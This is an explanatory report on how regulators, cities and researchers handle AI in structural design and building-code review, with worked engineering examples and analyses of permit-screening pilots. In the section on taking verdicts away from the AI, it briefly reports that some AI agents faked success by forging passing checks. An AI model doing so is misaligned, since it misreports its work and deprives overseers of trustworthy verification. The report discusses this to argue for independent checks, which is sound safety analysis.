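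Canadian regulators take much the same position as American ones. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's practice advisory *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024) holds professionals responsible for their work even when AI generated it. *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, supports "confident" as well as responsible use of AI and treats the tools as already part of practice. Canada's national architecture institute, RAIC (2026), sees many uses for AI, from concept generation to project administration. But it holds that AI does not replace the architect's duty of care, according to the Ontario Association of Architects' *RAIC Issues Statement on Artificial Intelligence in Architecture*.

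The United Kingdom has no general licence to practise engineering, so guidance of this kind has fewer licensing rules to build on. Chartered status is voluntary for most work, though Parliament has restricted who may do particular tasks. Under the Reservoirs Act 1975, for example, only an engineer from a government-appointed panel may take charge of building a large reservoir. British professional bodies mostly have to rely on persuasion to influence how engineers use AI. The *Advice Note on AI* (2026) from Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering bodies, refers members to a campaign on safe and ethical AI by the UK's Royal Academy of Engineering. The note's own advice relies on familiar principles of competence, accountability, verification and risk management.

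### Duties on people, not bans on machines

Nearly all of these texts place a duty on a licensed person and set no rules for the AI itself. The table sorts the main American ones by legal force.

| Text | Status | Who has the duty | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina's rule on seals | Law | Licensee | The board can discipline her |
| AI guidelines of the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors | Board guidance | Licensee | The board may conclude that she lacked responsible charge |
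| NCEES Position Statement 6.10 | Opinion of an association of boards | Licensees; state boards are to write rules | Nothing, unless a state adopts it |
| NCARB's statement | Opinion of an association of boards | Architects; boards that regulate AI | Nothing, unless a state adopts it |
| ASCE Policy Statement 573 | Society's opinion | Civil engineers | Nothing directly |
| NSPE ethics case | Society's ethics advice | Engineers | Nothing directly, though a board might reason the same way |

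This approach suits licensing boards, which can identify and discipline their licensees but have no means of inspecting an AI model. However, the texts are mainly about the engineer or architect who seals a design. They don't cover whether a building official may let AI issue a permit, or whether a laboratory may let AI certify a fire-alarm panel. The EU AI Act and guidance on operational technology partly fill these gaps.

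Another gap arises when a homeowner asks a chatbot to size a beam and never deals with a licensee. Laws against unlicensed practice may cover the company behind the chatbot. In November 2026 Rohit Chopra, who heads California's Business and Consumer Services Agency, said licensing rules still apply when companies use AI. The agency was considering court action against companies that break state rules, according to EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026).

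### New Hampshire's SB 640

The New Hampshire General Court's *Senate Bill 640-FN* (2026) came closer to restricting AI itself. The bill, which had 13 sponsors, would have barred anyone from using "Internet-based artificial intelligence" to offer the public a service that requires a professional licence, unless a licensed professional delivered it. Each offence would have carried a fine of up to $10,000, or the offender's gain if that was larger.

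In engineering, the bill would have stopped a website from selling AI-generated structural drawings with no engineer behind them. An engineer could still have used AI in her own office. The bill did not define "delivered", so it is less clear whether a website could have hired one engineer to seal hundreds of AI drawings a week. Its broad definition of AI covered any software for tasks that typically require human cognition, including predictive analytics, so an online beam calculator might have counted.

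The Senate narrowed the bill before passing it by voice vote on March 12. The amended text from the New Hampshire General Court restricted AI only in mental health services. For engineers, it would have left a general ban on unlicensed practice and a flat penalty of $10,000 per violation.

A House committee voted 11 to 1 against the bill, and the House killed it by voice vote on May 14, according to the docket in New Hampshire General Court's *SB640-FN* (2026). According to New Hampshire House of Representatives' *House Journal No. 13* (2026), the committee thought the subject was too technically complex, feared that broad definitions and rigid consent requirements would block useful low-risk tools, and expected the wording to become outdated as the technology advanced. But the Senate had already removed the consent requirements.

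The defeat is weak evidence of what legislators think about AI in engineering, because the clause covering engineers had been removed before the House voted. The journal also mentions a 2024 New Hampshire statute that requires human review of high-stakes AI decisions, but that law applies to state agencies, not private engineers.

### The self-interest objection

Engineers wrote most of the engineering texts, and they gain if only engineers can approve designs. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman observed that the pressure to license an occupation comes far more from its members than from customers who have suffered bad work, and argued that licences keep competitors out. NSPE's position on AI fits his argument rather well, since it would extend licensing standards to a new group of workers. Unions can gain similarly, and California's SB 1011 had "Workforce Protection"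 in its title.

Economic evidence partly supports the complaint. A 2015 White House report on occupational licensing found that it raised prices by 3 to 16 percent, while only two of the 12 studies it reviewed linked stricter licensing to better quality. The economists Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas later estimated that licensing an occupation reduces the total benefit workers and consumers get from it by about 12 percent. However, they compared occupations that some states license and others don't, and every state licenses engineers, so their estimate can't be used to work out how many collapses engineering licences prevent. Unlike a bad haircut, a bad beam can kill people who had no say in choosing the engineer.

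In 2015, the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that a licensing board controlled by people active in the occupation it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. The case, *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission*, concerned a board made up mostly of practising dentists. After dentists complained about cheaper competitors, the board sent at least 47 cease-and-desist letters to teeth-whitening businesses and others. The Court rejected the board's argument that antitrust law did not apply to it because it was a state agency.

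The ruling probably doesn't threaten guidelines that tell engineers to check their own work, because those don't exclude competitors. A board run by practising engineers would face more legal risk if it ordered an AI design company to stop trading without a state official reviewing the order. A statute avoids the problem, and a lawsuit brought by a state agency like Chopra's probably would too.

The profession can reply that it has not tried to keep AI out. NSPE's ethics board has accepted new design software since at least 1990, when it ruled that engineers could ethically seal documents made with computer-aided drafting and design. NCARB opposes limits on useful technology, and a profession trying to protect its members' hours would be unlikely to encourage them to automate. ASCE argues that someone must be accountable, which AI can't be.

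This is a good defence of how the profession treats tools, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about the seal. Engineers who use AI and remain the only people allowed to approve designs could benefit from both lower costs and limited competition. Fees may eventually show whether that is happening. The critics will have a strong case if AI does most of the drafting and clients pay as much as before for no more checking, but the profession's account will look more convincing if fees fall or engineers spend the saved time on review.

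## How far can AI be relied on to design a structure?

How much checking an AI-assisted design needs depends on how often the AI makes mistakes and what kind. Researchers measuring this in 2025 mostly began with textbook problems. *Integrating Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis* (2025) tested models on 20 word problems, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did best. A few months later, *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) tested Meta's LLaMA-3.3 on eight beam problems. The model showed a general understanding of the mechanics but did not reliably solve the same beam correctly on repeated attempts. It did much better when it wrote a short program to do the calculations.

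Models had more trouble with longer problems. *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that errors built up as a model worked through the many steps of describing a building frame, until the description was invalid. All three tests predate the strongest models of late 2026 and reveal little about what those models can do.

Newer models have nearly mastered calculations that have a single right answer. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists re-marked the models' answers on six physics tests. Among the answers they reviewed that had lost marks, most had lost them because of a flawed question, a wrong answer key or bad grading. After corrections, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one set of expert-level questions rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent. Such errors are a reason to check how a test works before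 drawing strong conclusions from a low score.

### Complete engineering jobs

An AI can go wrong in far more ways on a design job than on a physics question. In *PLE*, Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) set 85 such jobs, ten of them structural. In one, the AI had to size the steel deck, joists and framing of a roof for gravity, drifting snow and sideways forces. The jobs came with an average of 61 files each, including superseded drawings that the AI had to recognise and ignore.

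The researchers, who work at Google, tested 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which were the strongest public models by late November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, scoring 50.6 percent overall and 46.6 percent on the structural jobs.

This doesn't mean that half its structures would fall down. Each item in a structural design earned a score of

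s = 0.4p + 0.6GO′

Here p is the share of all requirements that the item meets. G is 1 if it meets every "hard" requirement, meaning one that concerns safety or feasibility, and 0 if it misses any. O′ measures how good the design is, which often means how cheap. It runs from 0 for a compliant design that nobody has tried to improve to 1 for one as cheap as any compliant design could be. Three cases show how this works out:

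- A design that meets 91 percent of the requirements but misses a hard one scores 0.4 × 0.91, or 36 percent.
- A design that meets every requirement but makes no attempt at economy scores 40 percent.
- A design that meets every requirement and gets halfway to the best possible cost scores 70 percent.

A safe but wasteful design therefore scores barely more than a dangerous one. The share of items that met every hard requirement is more informative for approval. On the jobs built this way, Claude Opus 5.5 met 91 percent of the requirements on average, but only 41.3 percent of its items met all the hard ones. The Hyatt Regency walkways fell because of one type of connection, so a design that meets 91 percent of its requirements may still be useless.

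The model may do better in an ordinary office than it did in this test. Han and colleagues deliberately made the structural jobs hard, redesigning any that an AI solver did too well on. The scoring also pushed the model towards cheap designs with little safety margin, whereas an engineer in an office could tell it to be more cautious. The results include no scores for human engineers, so they don't show whether the model did worse than a person would have.

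The results also varied from one attempt to the next. When Claude Opus 5.5 did the same job three times with the same tools, its best and worst scores differed by 15 points on average.

### Reading the drawings

A structural designer has to read dimensions, levels and notes off drawings before calculating anything, and even the strongest models are still weak at interpreting pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

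On Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's test of easy questions, the five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants of a question correctly on repeated tries, the same five averaged 85.8 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4 percent, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. The results probably overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each group of variants around a question that at least one older model had got wrong.

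Consistency matters because a design depends on many readings. Suppose an AI reads each dimension correctly 97 percent of the time, and a framing plan has 20 dimensions that affect the beam sizes. If the errors are independent, the chance that it reads all 20 correctly is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 percent.

Models appear to do even worse at counting. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, they got between 4.6 and 27.5 percent of the counting questions right. But general tests of this kind may be a poor guide to how well models read engineering drawings, which are clean, labelled and full of repeated conventions. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions about drawings of real bridges and tunnels, and each wrong option matches a particular misreading. GPT-6 Astra got 93 to 95 percent right. Among the questions about single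 sheets, it scored lowest, at 87 percent, on those about what a count on the drawing includes.

The same model did much worse when it had to revise a design. In 19 tasks it received a finished sheet, the rest of the drawing set and one or more new dimensions, and had to redraw the sheet to match. It removed 82 percent of the outdated values but got only 48 percent of the required new values right.

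One of these tasks concerned the reinforcing bars in the cap of an abutment, the support at the end of a bridge. One bar's length increased from 3,430 to 5,042 mm, which changed the lengths and numbers of others. GPT-6 Astra got three of the five types of bar right, but it made the fourth 7,902 mm long instead of 8,712 mm and left the fifth unchanged, so every total was wrong. The model had drawn the cap as a rectangle, although the designer's was skewed.

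Zheng and colleagues scored each sheet against the designer's own but didn't test the strength of the design it showed, so nobody knows how many of the wrong sheets would have been unsafe. Still, skill at reading drawings seems to be a poor predictor of skill at design. *CivilBench* (2026), a separate test of models that interpret images, reached a similar conclusion about visual recognition and engineering reasoning.

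### Errors of calculation and errors of assumption

An engineer can find a calculation error by redoing the calculation, but this will not reveal a wrong assumption, such as the rectangular cap, because the same assumption leads to the same wrong answer.

One example is a steel floor beam that spans 8 m and rests freely on a support at each end. The beams are 4 m apart, so each one carries a 4 m width of floor, called its tributary width. The floor and everything on it impose a load of 7.5 kilonewtons (kN) per square metre, including the code's safety factors. One kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kg. The steel is grade 355, which yields at 355 newtons per square millimetre.

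The engineer divides the greatest bending moment by the strength of the steel to find the minimum plastic modulus the beam needs. The plastic modulus is a property of the cross-section's shape that determines how much bending the beam can resist. Suppose an AI does the same calculation but misreads the spacing on the drawing as 3 m.

| Step | Correct spacing | AI's spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Tributary width | 4 m | 3 m |
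| Load on the beam, w | 30 kN/m | 22.5 kN/m |
| Greatest bending moment, wL²/8 | 240 kNm | 180 kNm |
| Plastic modulus needed | 676 cm³ | 507 cm³ |

Every line in the AI's column after the first follows correctly from the one above. But a beam that can resist only 180 kNm has to resist 240 kNm, so it is overstressed by a third.

The beam might still hold for years. European codes require designers to multiply the expected loads by about 1.4, so with the floor fully loaded the actual moment would be about 240 ÷ 1.4 = 171 kNm, just under the beam's limit. The misreading would have used up nearly all the safety margin without any visible sign, and a tenant who brought in heavy filing cabinets could then overload the beam.

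A second AI that started from 22.5 kN/m would approve this beam, and so would a careful engineer who checked only the arithmetic. Somebody has to reread the spacing on the drawing to catch the error. Engineers misread drawings too, and none of these tests measured how often.

### Taking the verdict away from the AI

Calculation errors are much easier to catch, as long as something other than the AI checks for them. Programmers already use such checks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that AI agents working on software overlooked their own error in 76 percent of cases when they reasoned about what they had done. They still completed 72 percent of the tasks, because automatic tests caught many of the mistakes. In open-ended tasks with no such test, some agents faked success, for example by forging a passing check, so the AI must not be able to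 tamper with whatever checks its work.

In *Vibe Building*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried this division of work on the structural frames of buildings. A language model proposed changes such as an extra wall or a different concrete grade. A physics engine, a program that calculates how a structure responds to gravity, wind and earthquakes, then checked the design against each limit in the building code, and only the engine could accept it. If the design failed, the model received the list of failures and tried again, using at most 15 simulations.

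The researchers then replaced the engine with an AI judge and kept everything else the same. The judge accepted 49 percent of the designs, but when the engine checked them afterwards, only 21 percent of all the designs complied. Of the accepted designs, 58 percent broke the code. A stronger AI judge was hardly better, at 57 percent.

The comparison put the AI judge at a disadvantage, because it saw the design and the limits but no simulation results. AI agents that could run the simulations and decide when to stop sometimes did well. With one of the four language models, 87 percent of such an agent's designs complied, compared with 77 percent for the researchers' own system. The stronger lesson is probably that an AI shouldn't accept a structure without a calculation. None of the four models was among the strongest of late 2026, so a better model might be a better judge.

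The physics engine didn't check a rule that a beam's clear span must be at least four times its depth, and on one set of buildings every system produced designs that broke the rule, at rates from 43 to 72 percent. When the researchers added the rule to the loop, the share of designs that satisfied the engine fell from 91 to 62 percent, because many had passed only by using columns that were too thick. But the share that also passed all the later checks rose from 36 to 45 percent. Those checks relied on the same physical model as the engine, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, so both could have missed an error in that model.

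### The lower-bound theorem

A physics engine is a complicated program that the engineer has to trust. For many structures, the lower-bound theorem of plasticity provides a simpler kind of evidence. Under this theorem, a ductile structure can carry a given set of loads if someone can write down internal forces that balance those loads everywhere in the structure and nowhere exceed what the material can resist. A structure is ductile if any part that reaches its full strength keeps stretching or bending without breaking.

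The forces a designer calculates don't have to be the ones that will actually occur. When one part of a ductile structure reaches its limit, it yields and passes any further load to parts with spare strength. The structure collapses only when no arrangement of forces could carry the load, and the calculated forces are an arrangement that can. The theorem is general enough that researchers have applied it to masonry domes, in *Collapse capacity of masonry domes under horizontal loads* (2021), and to an asteroid, in *Analysis of Asteroid (216) Kleopatra using dynamical and structural constraints* (2013).

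To see how this helps with an AI's design, suppose the same 8 m beam carries the correct load of 30 kN/m, but both ends are fixed so that they can't rotate. The beam now bends at its ends as well as in the middle. Equilibrium requires only that the moment at each end and the moment in the middle add up to wL²/8, which is 240 kNm. The usual elastic analysis gives 160 kNm at each end and 80 kNm in the middle.

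Suppose the AI proposes a lighter beam, which can resist 120 kNm at any point, and offers as evidence a moment of 120 kNm at the ends and 120 in the middle. The engineer makes two comparisons:

1. **Balance:** 120 + 120 = 240, so the forces are in equilibrium with the load.
2. **Strength:** Neither moment is more than 120, so the beam can resist both.

Once she has done the same for the shear forces and the end supports, she has proved that the beam is strong enough. She doesn't need to know how the AI chose the numbers or whether it understood them. If it had offered 100 at the ends and 120 in the middle, she would have added them to get 220 and rejected the evidence at once. If the AI chooses the forces poorly, a sound beam can fail her check, but a beam that is too weak will fail whatever forces the AI chooses.

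The engineer could even ignore the AI's forces and have a computer search for a valid set. *Automated formulation and resolution of limit analysis problems* (2020) describes how to turn this search into a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods solve reliably. The solution gives the factor by which the load could grow before collapse, and any valid set of forces gives a factor at or below the true one. A building department could run such a program on every frame that applicants submit, whether a person or an AI designed it.

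The free-body diagram of the Hyatt Regency connection is the same kind of check, but it helps only if somebody draws it. The evidence therefore has to cover every joint that carries load to the ground, including any that nobody thought to design.

### Where the proof stops

The theorem is about strength, but a slender part can buckle under a load far below what its cross-section could resist. For example, a post made of square steel tube, 100 mm wide with walls 5 mm thick, has a cross-section that could resist about 660 kN of compression. But if the post is 5 m tall and its ends are free to rotate, the standard buckling formula (π²EI/L², where E is the stiffness of steel, I depends on the section's shape and L is the post's height) predicts that it will bow sideways at about 230 kN. Buckling brought down the roof of an arena in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1978. A program can check for buckling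 separately, but the engineer then has to rely on formulas that depend on how well neighbouring parts brace the post.

The proof also fails, for a different reason, when parts are brittle. In the beam with fixed ends, the ends reach their limit of 120 kNm when the load is only 22.5 kN/m. They must then keep bending without losing strength while the load rises to 30 kN/m. If a weld cracks before then, the beam cannot reach the assumed split of 120 kNm at the ends and 120 kNm at midspan. Glass, poor welds and concrete with too little reinforcement can all fail suddenly.

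A wrong load is a more awkward problem than either of these. If the load is taken as 22.5 kN/m instead of 30, the theorem will prove that the undersized floor beam is adequate. Wrong site data has the same effect, because a calculation can show that a foundation is in equilibrium with soil that isn't at the site. *Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* (2022) partly addresses this by calculating the worst case over a range of possible loads and strengths. But somebody has to choose the range, and a designer who believes that the beams are 3 m apart has no reason to include the load for a 4 m spacing.

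Mathematicians don't face this difficulty. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, an advance that Kelly and colleagues contrast with the easy questions that models still fail. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mathematicians can accept it without trusting the AI because the specification is complete, and nothing outside the file could make the result false. They can read the statement, confirm that it means what they intended, and leave the rest to the checker.

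A calculation can come close to proving that a beam can carry 30 kN/m, but it can't prove that a floor is safe, because that also depends on what people will put on the floor, the spacing shown on the drawing, and whether the welder did the job properly. An AI could help with these questions too, for instance by listing every assumption in a design along with the drawing or soil report it came from. The engineer could then use the hours she saves on arithmetic to check that list against the site and the client's plans.

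## Can software decide that a building meets life-safety codes?

Checking a building against life-safety codes looks easier for software than designing its frame, because the requirements are already written down. Many are prescriptive, meaning they set fixed limits that a program can check, such as a minimum exit width, a maximum walking distance to the exit or a minimum fire rating for the wall around it.

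Other clauses call for judgement. An applicant may depart from a prescriptive rule if the alternative is at least as safe. A fire engineer may justify an unusual design by calculating how people would escape from it. If the code has no category for a building's use, the building official has to decide which category that use most resembles.

### Two stairs on the fifth floor

The rule on exit separation illustrates both kinds of decision. The International Building Code requires the two exits on a floor to be far enough apart that one fire is unlikely to block both. The minimum distance is half the floor's longest diagonal, or a third if sprinklers protect the whole building. Suppose the fifth floor of the Seattle apartment building is a 200-by-60-foot rectangle, and the doors to its two stairs are 80 feet apart.

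1. **Diagonal:** √(200² + 60²) = 209 feet.
2. **With sprinklers throughout:** The doors must be at least 209 ÷ 3 = 70 feet apart, so the plan passes.
3. **With sprinklers in only part of the building:** They must be at least 209 ÷ 2 = 104 feet apart, so the plan fails.

A program won't get this arithmetic wrong. But it has to find the right doors on the drawing and work out how far the sprinklers extend, which may depend on a note on another sheet.

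Now suppose the doors are only 60 feet apart because the lot is an awkward shape. The architect proposes a system that keeps smoke out of the corridor, and asks the official to accept it as equivalent. To support the request, a fire engineer compares the time people need to escape with the time before smoke makes the corridor unusable. Say the alarm sounds 60 seconds after the fire starts, residents take 180 seconds to wake up and leave their flats, and the walk to a stair takes 90 seconds. They need 330 seconds. If the corridor stays usable for 420 seconds in a computer model, they have 90 seconds to spare.

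That margin depends on assumptions the engineer chose. If residents take 300 seconds to start moving, they need 450 seconds in total, and the last of them will still be in the corridor when it fills with smoke. The engineer also chooses how quickly the fire grows. In the standard model, heat output rises with the square of time, and a "medium" fire reaches about 1 megawatt in 300 seconds, while a "fast" one takes 150. Assuming a fast fire would shorten the 420 seconds.

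The code requires the official to find that the alternative is at least equivalent, without specifying which assumptions suit this building or how much margin is enough. An AI might give a sensible opinion, but its accuracy is much harder to measure here than on the 70-foot rule because the code contains no answer to check it against.

### Seattle's trial

The Daily Journal of Commerce's *Can AI be used to speed the permitting process?* (July 2026) reported that the AI tool CivCheck had been 87 percent accurate at finding incomplete applications and 92 percent accurate at assessing compliance in a trial the City of Seattle ran in 2025. The city's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* explains what these figures measured.

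CivCheck uses AI to turn plans and forms into structured data, then applies fixed rules to decide whether each item passes. Even when a rule is right, the result can be wrong if the AI misreads a drawing, which is a known weakness of AI models. The city tried CivCheck on townhouses, single-family homes and backyard cottages, which come under a simpler code than the apartment building would.

CivCheck screened 29 applications for completeness after staff had already processed them and recorded 90 reasons for rejection. It found 48 of these reasons and missed 7. The other 35 concerned requirements it had not been set up to check. CivCheck therefore found 87 percent of the 55 reasons it was set up to find, but 53 percent of the 90 that applicants would have to address to avoid rejection. *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?* (2026), the city's summary of the trial, concludes that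 coverage matters as much as accuracy.

CivCheck also flagged a missing land survey in four cases where staff had decided a survey was unnecessary. One site had steep slopes, which normally require a survey, but all the work was inside an existing basement. So even checking for a missing document can take judgement.

The city set up 67 compliance checks. Twenty-seven concerned fire protection or escape routes, including smoke alarms, stair widths and bedroom windows large enough to climb out of. Most of the rest concerned zoning and room requirements. Reviewers examined 57 applications as usual, then looked at CivCheck's results. They agreed with the results on 91.7 percent of 1,262 individual checks.

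### What the 92 percent measures

Even if this figure were the share of violations that CivCheck caught, the software could still miss violations in many plans. If a plan has five violations and the software catches each with probability 0.92, independently of the others, it catches all five with probability 0.92⁵, or 66 percent. About 34 percent of such plans would keep at least one violation.

But 92 percent is the rate of agreement, which also counts the items that CivCheck correctly passed. If 92 percent of the items in a set of plans complied, software that passed every item would score 92 percent without catching any violations.

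In 6.4 percent of the checks, or about 81, CivCheck passed something the reviewer wanted corrected, which is 1.4 missed corrections per application. In another 1.9 percent, or about 24, it flagged something the reviewer accepted.

The city didn't publish how many of the 1,262 checks involved a real violation, so outsiders can't calculate the share of violations that CivCheck caught. The table shows what that share would be under different assumptions, given the 81 misses.

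| Share of checks with a real violation | Violations | Share caught | Plans with five violations that keep at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 126 | 36% | Over 99% |
| 25% | 316 | 74% | 77% |
| 50% | 631 | 87% | 50% |
| 80% | 1,010 | 92% | 34% |

CivCheck could have caught 92 percent of violations only if four in every five checks involved a violation. That is unlikely even for poor applications, so the true catch rate was probably lower and the 34 percent figure is probably too low. If the misses cluster, for instance because CivCheck misreads a whole sheet, fewer plans would have a missed violation, but some would have several.

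The trial may understate what the software can do, because it took the reviewers' decisions as correct, although reviewers also make mistakes, and because CivCheck improved as its developers adjusted it. A tool that catches three-quarters of violations before a person looks at the plans is well worth having. Of the applications the city sampled for common errors, 44 percent had a problem with smoke alarms and the same share had one with carbon monoxide alarms. Software could help an applicant fix those problems in an afternoon.

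The overall figure also counts all errors equally, so overlooking a missing parking space matters as much as overlooking a missing smoke alarm. Before letting software approve anything, a city would need to know what share of violations the software catches for each life-safety requirement, and it would need enough real violations of each to measure that share.

Seattle recommended a larger pilot of only CivCheck's completeness checks, which applicants could choose to use before the normal staff review. It did not propose letting CivCheck approve anything. One reason for the narrow scope was that the Land Use Code and Seattle Residential Code are hard to translate into unambiguous rules, and the city saw limits to simplifying codes that deal with life safety.

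### Four other places

The other cities have published less about accuracy and more about speed. In the table, the figures for Honolulu, Denver and Louisville come from Sequeira's *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*, and the information about Los Angeles comes from LA County (2025) and LA County's *Rebuilding Together Workshop* (2026).

| Place | What the software does | Reported result | Who decides |
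|---|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | CivCheck checks applications against local codes | Review cycles fell from 3.4 to 1.4 for one- and two-family homes | City staff |
| Denver | CivCheck screens applications and plans | None yet; the city wants first-round acceptance to rise from 37% to 80% | City staff |
| Louisville | Flags missing information | Early tests suggest at least 50% fewer avoidable resubmissions | City staff |
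| Los Angeles city and county | Archistar checks plans for homes lost in the 2025 fires, at first mainly against zoning rules | None on accuracy | City or county staff |

Honolulu's results are the most impressive, though they come from the city and the vendor. Applications that went through CivCheck needed an average of 7.7 corrections, compared with 23.5 for those that didn't, and the average time in the permitting process fell from 73 to 32.5 days. But Honolulu was replacing its whole permitting system at about the same time, and careful applicants may have been more likely to use the tool. Fewer corrections could mean that the plans were better or that reviewers looked less closely at plans the software had passed.

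Denver agreed to pay about $4.6 million over five years for an AI tool. Flor Alvidrez, the only council member to vote against the contract, had heard from local architects and developers that AI might not cope with complicated zoning rules and unusual sites. The tool will "preserve" professional judgement and accountability in final decisions, according to a statement in PYMNTS's *AI Tackles the Paperwork Problem Blocking America’s Housing Permits*.

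Los Angeles will waive its plan check for some fire rebuilds on the word of a licensed professional, but not on the result of a software check. In the pilot, reported by StateScoop, the professional certifies that the plans meet the residential code. Inspectors still visit the finished house. In a separate process, described in HeySoCal's *State to launch AI tool to help speed up approvals*, owners run their plans through Archistar before submitting them for approval, but a pass from the software doesn't excuse them from review.

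### SolarAPP+

Software already issues permits for rooftop solar panels without a plan reviewer. The US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) developed one such program, SolarAPP+, with code and safety organisations and the solar industry, and cities began using it in 2020 and 2021. A 2022 California law requires most of the state's cities and counties to offer instant online permits of this kind for home solar systems of up to 38.4 kilowatts.

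SolarAPP+ handles a narrow range of projects. It began with panels mounted parallel to the roof of a house and later added batteries. Projects outside its limits go to ordinary plan review. The installer answers questions about the roof, wiring and equipment, and chooses products from lists of certified models, rather than uploading drawings for an AI to interpret. The program checks the answers against the electrical and building codes and issues a permit only once every answer passes.

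One of the rules such a program has to test protects the metal bar inside a home's electrical panel that distributes current to the circuits. With solar panels, current can enter the bar from both the grid and the roof. Under a common version of the rule, the main breaker's rating plus 125 percent of the solar system's output current must not exceed 120 percent of the bar's rating. For a 200-amp bar with a 200-amp main breaker, the sum is:

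- **Allowed in total:** 1.2 × 200 = 240 amps.
- **Left for solar:** 240 − 200 = 40 amps.
- **Largest solar output:** 40 ÷ 1.25 = 32 amps, which is about 7.7 kilowatts at 240 volts.

A 10-kilowatt system produces about 42 amps, so the program would reject it and the installer would have to choose a smaller system or a different connection. If the installer enters the wrong rating for the bar, the program can approve an unsafe connection. An inspector still visits the house after installation, with a checklist based on the approved design, and can read the rating on the panel's label.

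NREL's review of permits from 2023 found that a typical SolarAPP+ project passed its final inspection about 14 business days sooner than one that went through ordinary review, and that SolarAPP+ projects did not fail inspection more often. This is fairly good evidence, though not proof, that the missing plan review did little harm. Installers chose which route to use, so the two groups may have differed, and inspections can miss problems.

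Much of this success came from choosing a suitable task. The projects resemble one another, the equipment has already passed safety tests, and an inspector can see most of what matters. Mistakes are fairly cheap to fix, because an electrician can replace a breaker in an hour. But if an inspector finds that two finished stairs are too close together, the owner faces a large bill and officials will be under pressure to accept the stairs as built.

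A city could restrict a learned model in the same way, by limiting it to simple projects, requiring certified products, sending anything unusual to a person and keeping the site inspection. But the inspection record of SolarAPP+ wouldn't apply to the model. An engineer can test the SolarAPP+ rule about the bar at 32 and 33 amps and know how it will treat every later application. A learned model that passes the same test may still make mistakes when the information appears in an unfamiliar layout, and an update could introduce new errors.

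CivCheck keeps part of the advantage by using fixed rules to reach the verdict. Its weak point is the AI's reading of the plans, which the applicant can check. Denver's version fills in an interactive form that applicants can review and correct, according to Route Fifty's *Denver launches AI platform to boost permitting efficiency and housing development* (2026). If applicants do read the form, the process is closer to SolarAPP+, where a person supplies the facts and the program applies the rules.

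### What delay costs

Cities are interested in these tools mainly because permits take so long. In Seattle, a typical project of the kind in the trial spent about 55 days in initial screening and another 161 days in plan review. A Denver homeowner quoted by Route Fifty applied in 2022 to renovate an old house and waited nine months for anyone to look at the application. *Accelerating Housing Production* (2026), from the Harvard Kennedy School Government Performance Lab, lists slow permitting as one of four main barriers to building homes that came up in interviews.

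Sequeira describes an August 2026 paper in the *Journal of Urban Economics* that used data on apartment projects Los Angeles permitted between 2010 and 2022 to study the effect of approval delays. The paper estimated that cutting approval times by 25 percent could have raised the rate of housing production by almost 24 percent, including both projects that would have finished sooner and new ones that faster approval would have encouraged. If the estimate is roughly right, delay greatly reduces housing production. It may also make people somewhat less safe, because those who can't move into a new building with sprinklers may stay in an old one without them.

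AI plan review can remove only some of the delay in permitting. Honolulu's permitting director, Dawn Takeuchi Apuna, estimates that applicants account for at least half the time a permit takes. If so, halving the city's share would shorten the process by at most a quarter. In Seattle, an average of six teams review a plan in parallel, so speeding up one team helps only if the others were waiting for it.

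When Seattle's programme began, the mayor's office thought AI could cut housing review cycles by 50 percent or more, according to GeekWire's *Seattle to deploy AI to speed up housing*. The later evaluation estimated that CivCheck could cut plan review cycles by 9 to 27 percent, depending on how many checks the city could automate. It estimated a larger gain for the initial screening, whose median length would fall from about 55 days to 29 with the checks used in the trial, and to 8 if the software covered every requirement. The largest estimated gains therefore came from finding missing paperwork, which software can do without deciding whether a building is safe.

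### Private reviewers

California and Florida have tried to reduce delay by letting applicants hire a private professional in place of the city's reviewer. Under California's AB 253, which took effect in October 2025, an applicant for a housing permit may hire a private plan checker if the city expects plan review to take more than 30 days or gives no estimate. The city then has 10 business days to act on the checker's report. Burke, Williams & Sorensen's *New 2026 Laws Impacting Building Permits for New Housing* (2026) adds that the applicant must protect the city against claims for injury or damage.

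AB 2418, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, does something similar for alterations to small offices. GovBuddy's *AB 2418* (2026) limits it to buildings of up to three storeys and spaces for up to 49 people. An applicant may hire a reviewer only after excessive delay, and only if the city can't find one itself. The reviewer must be a licensed engineer or architect who also holds a plans examiner's certificate and has no financial interest in the permit or the plans. The reviewer must state under penalty of perjury whether the plans comply. The city must audit at least 20 percent of the permits it issues this way.

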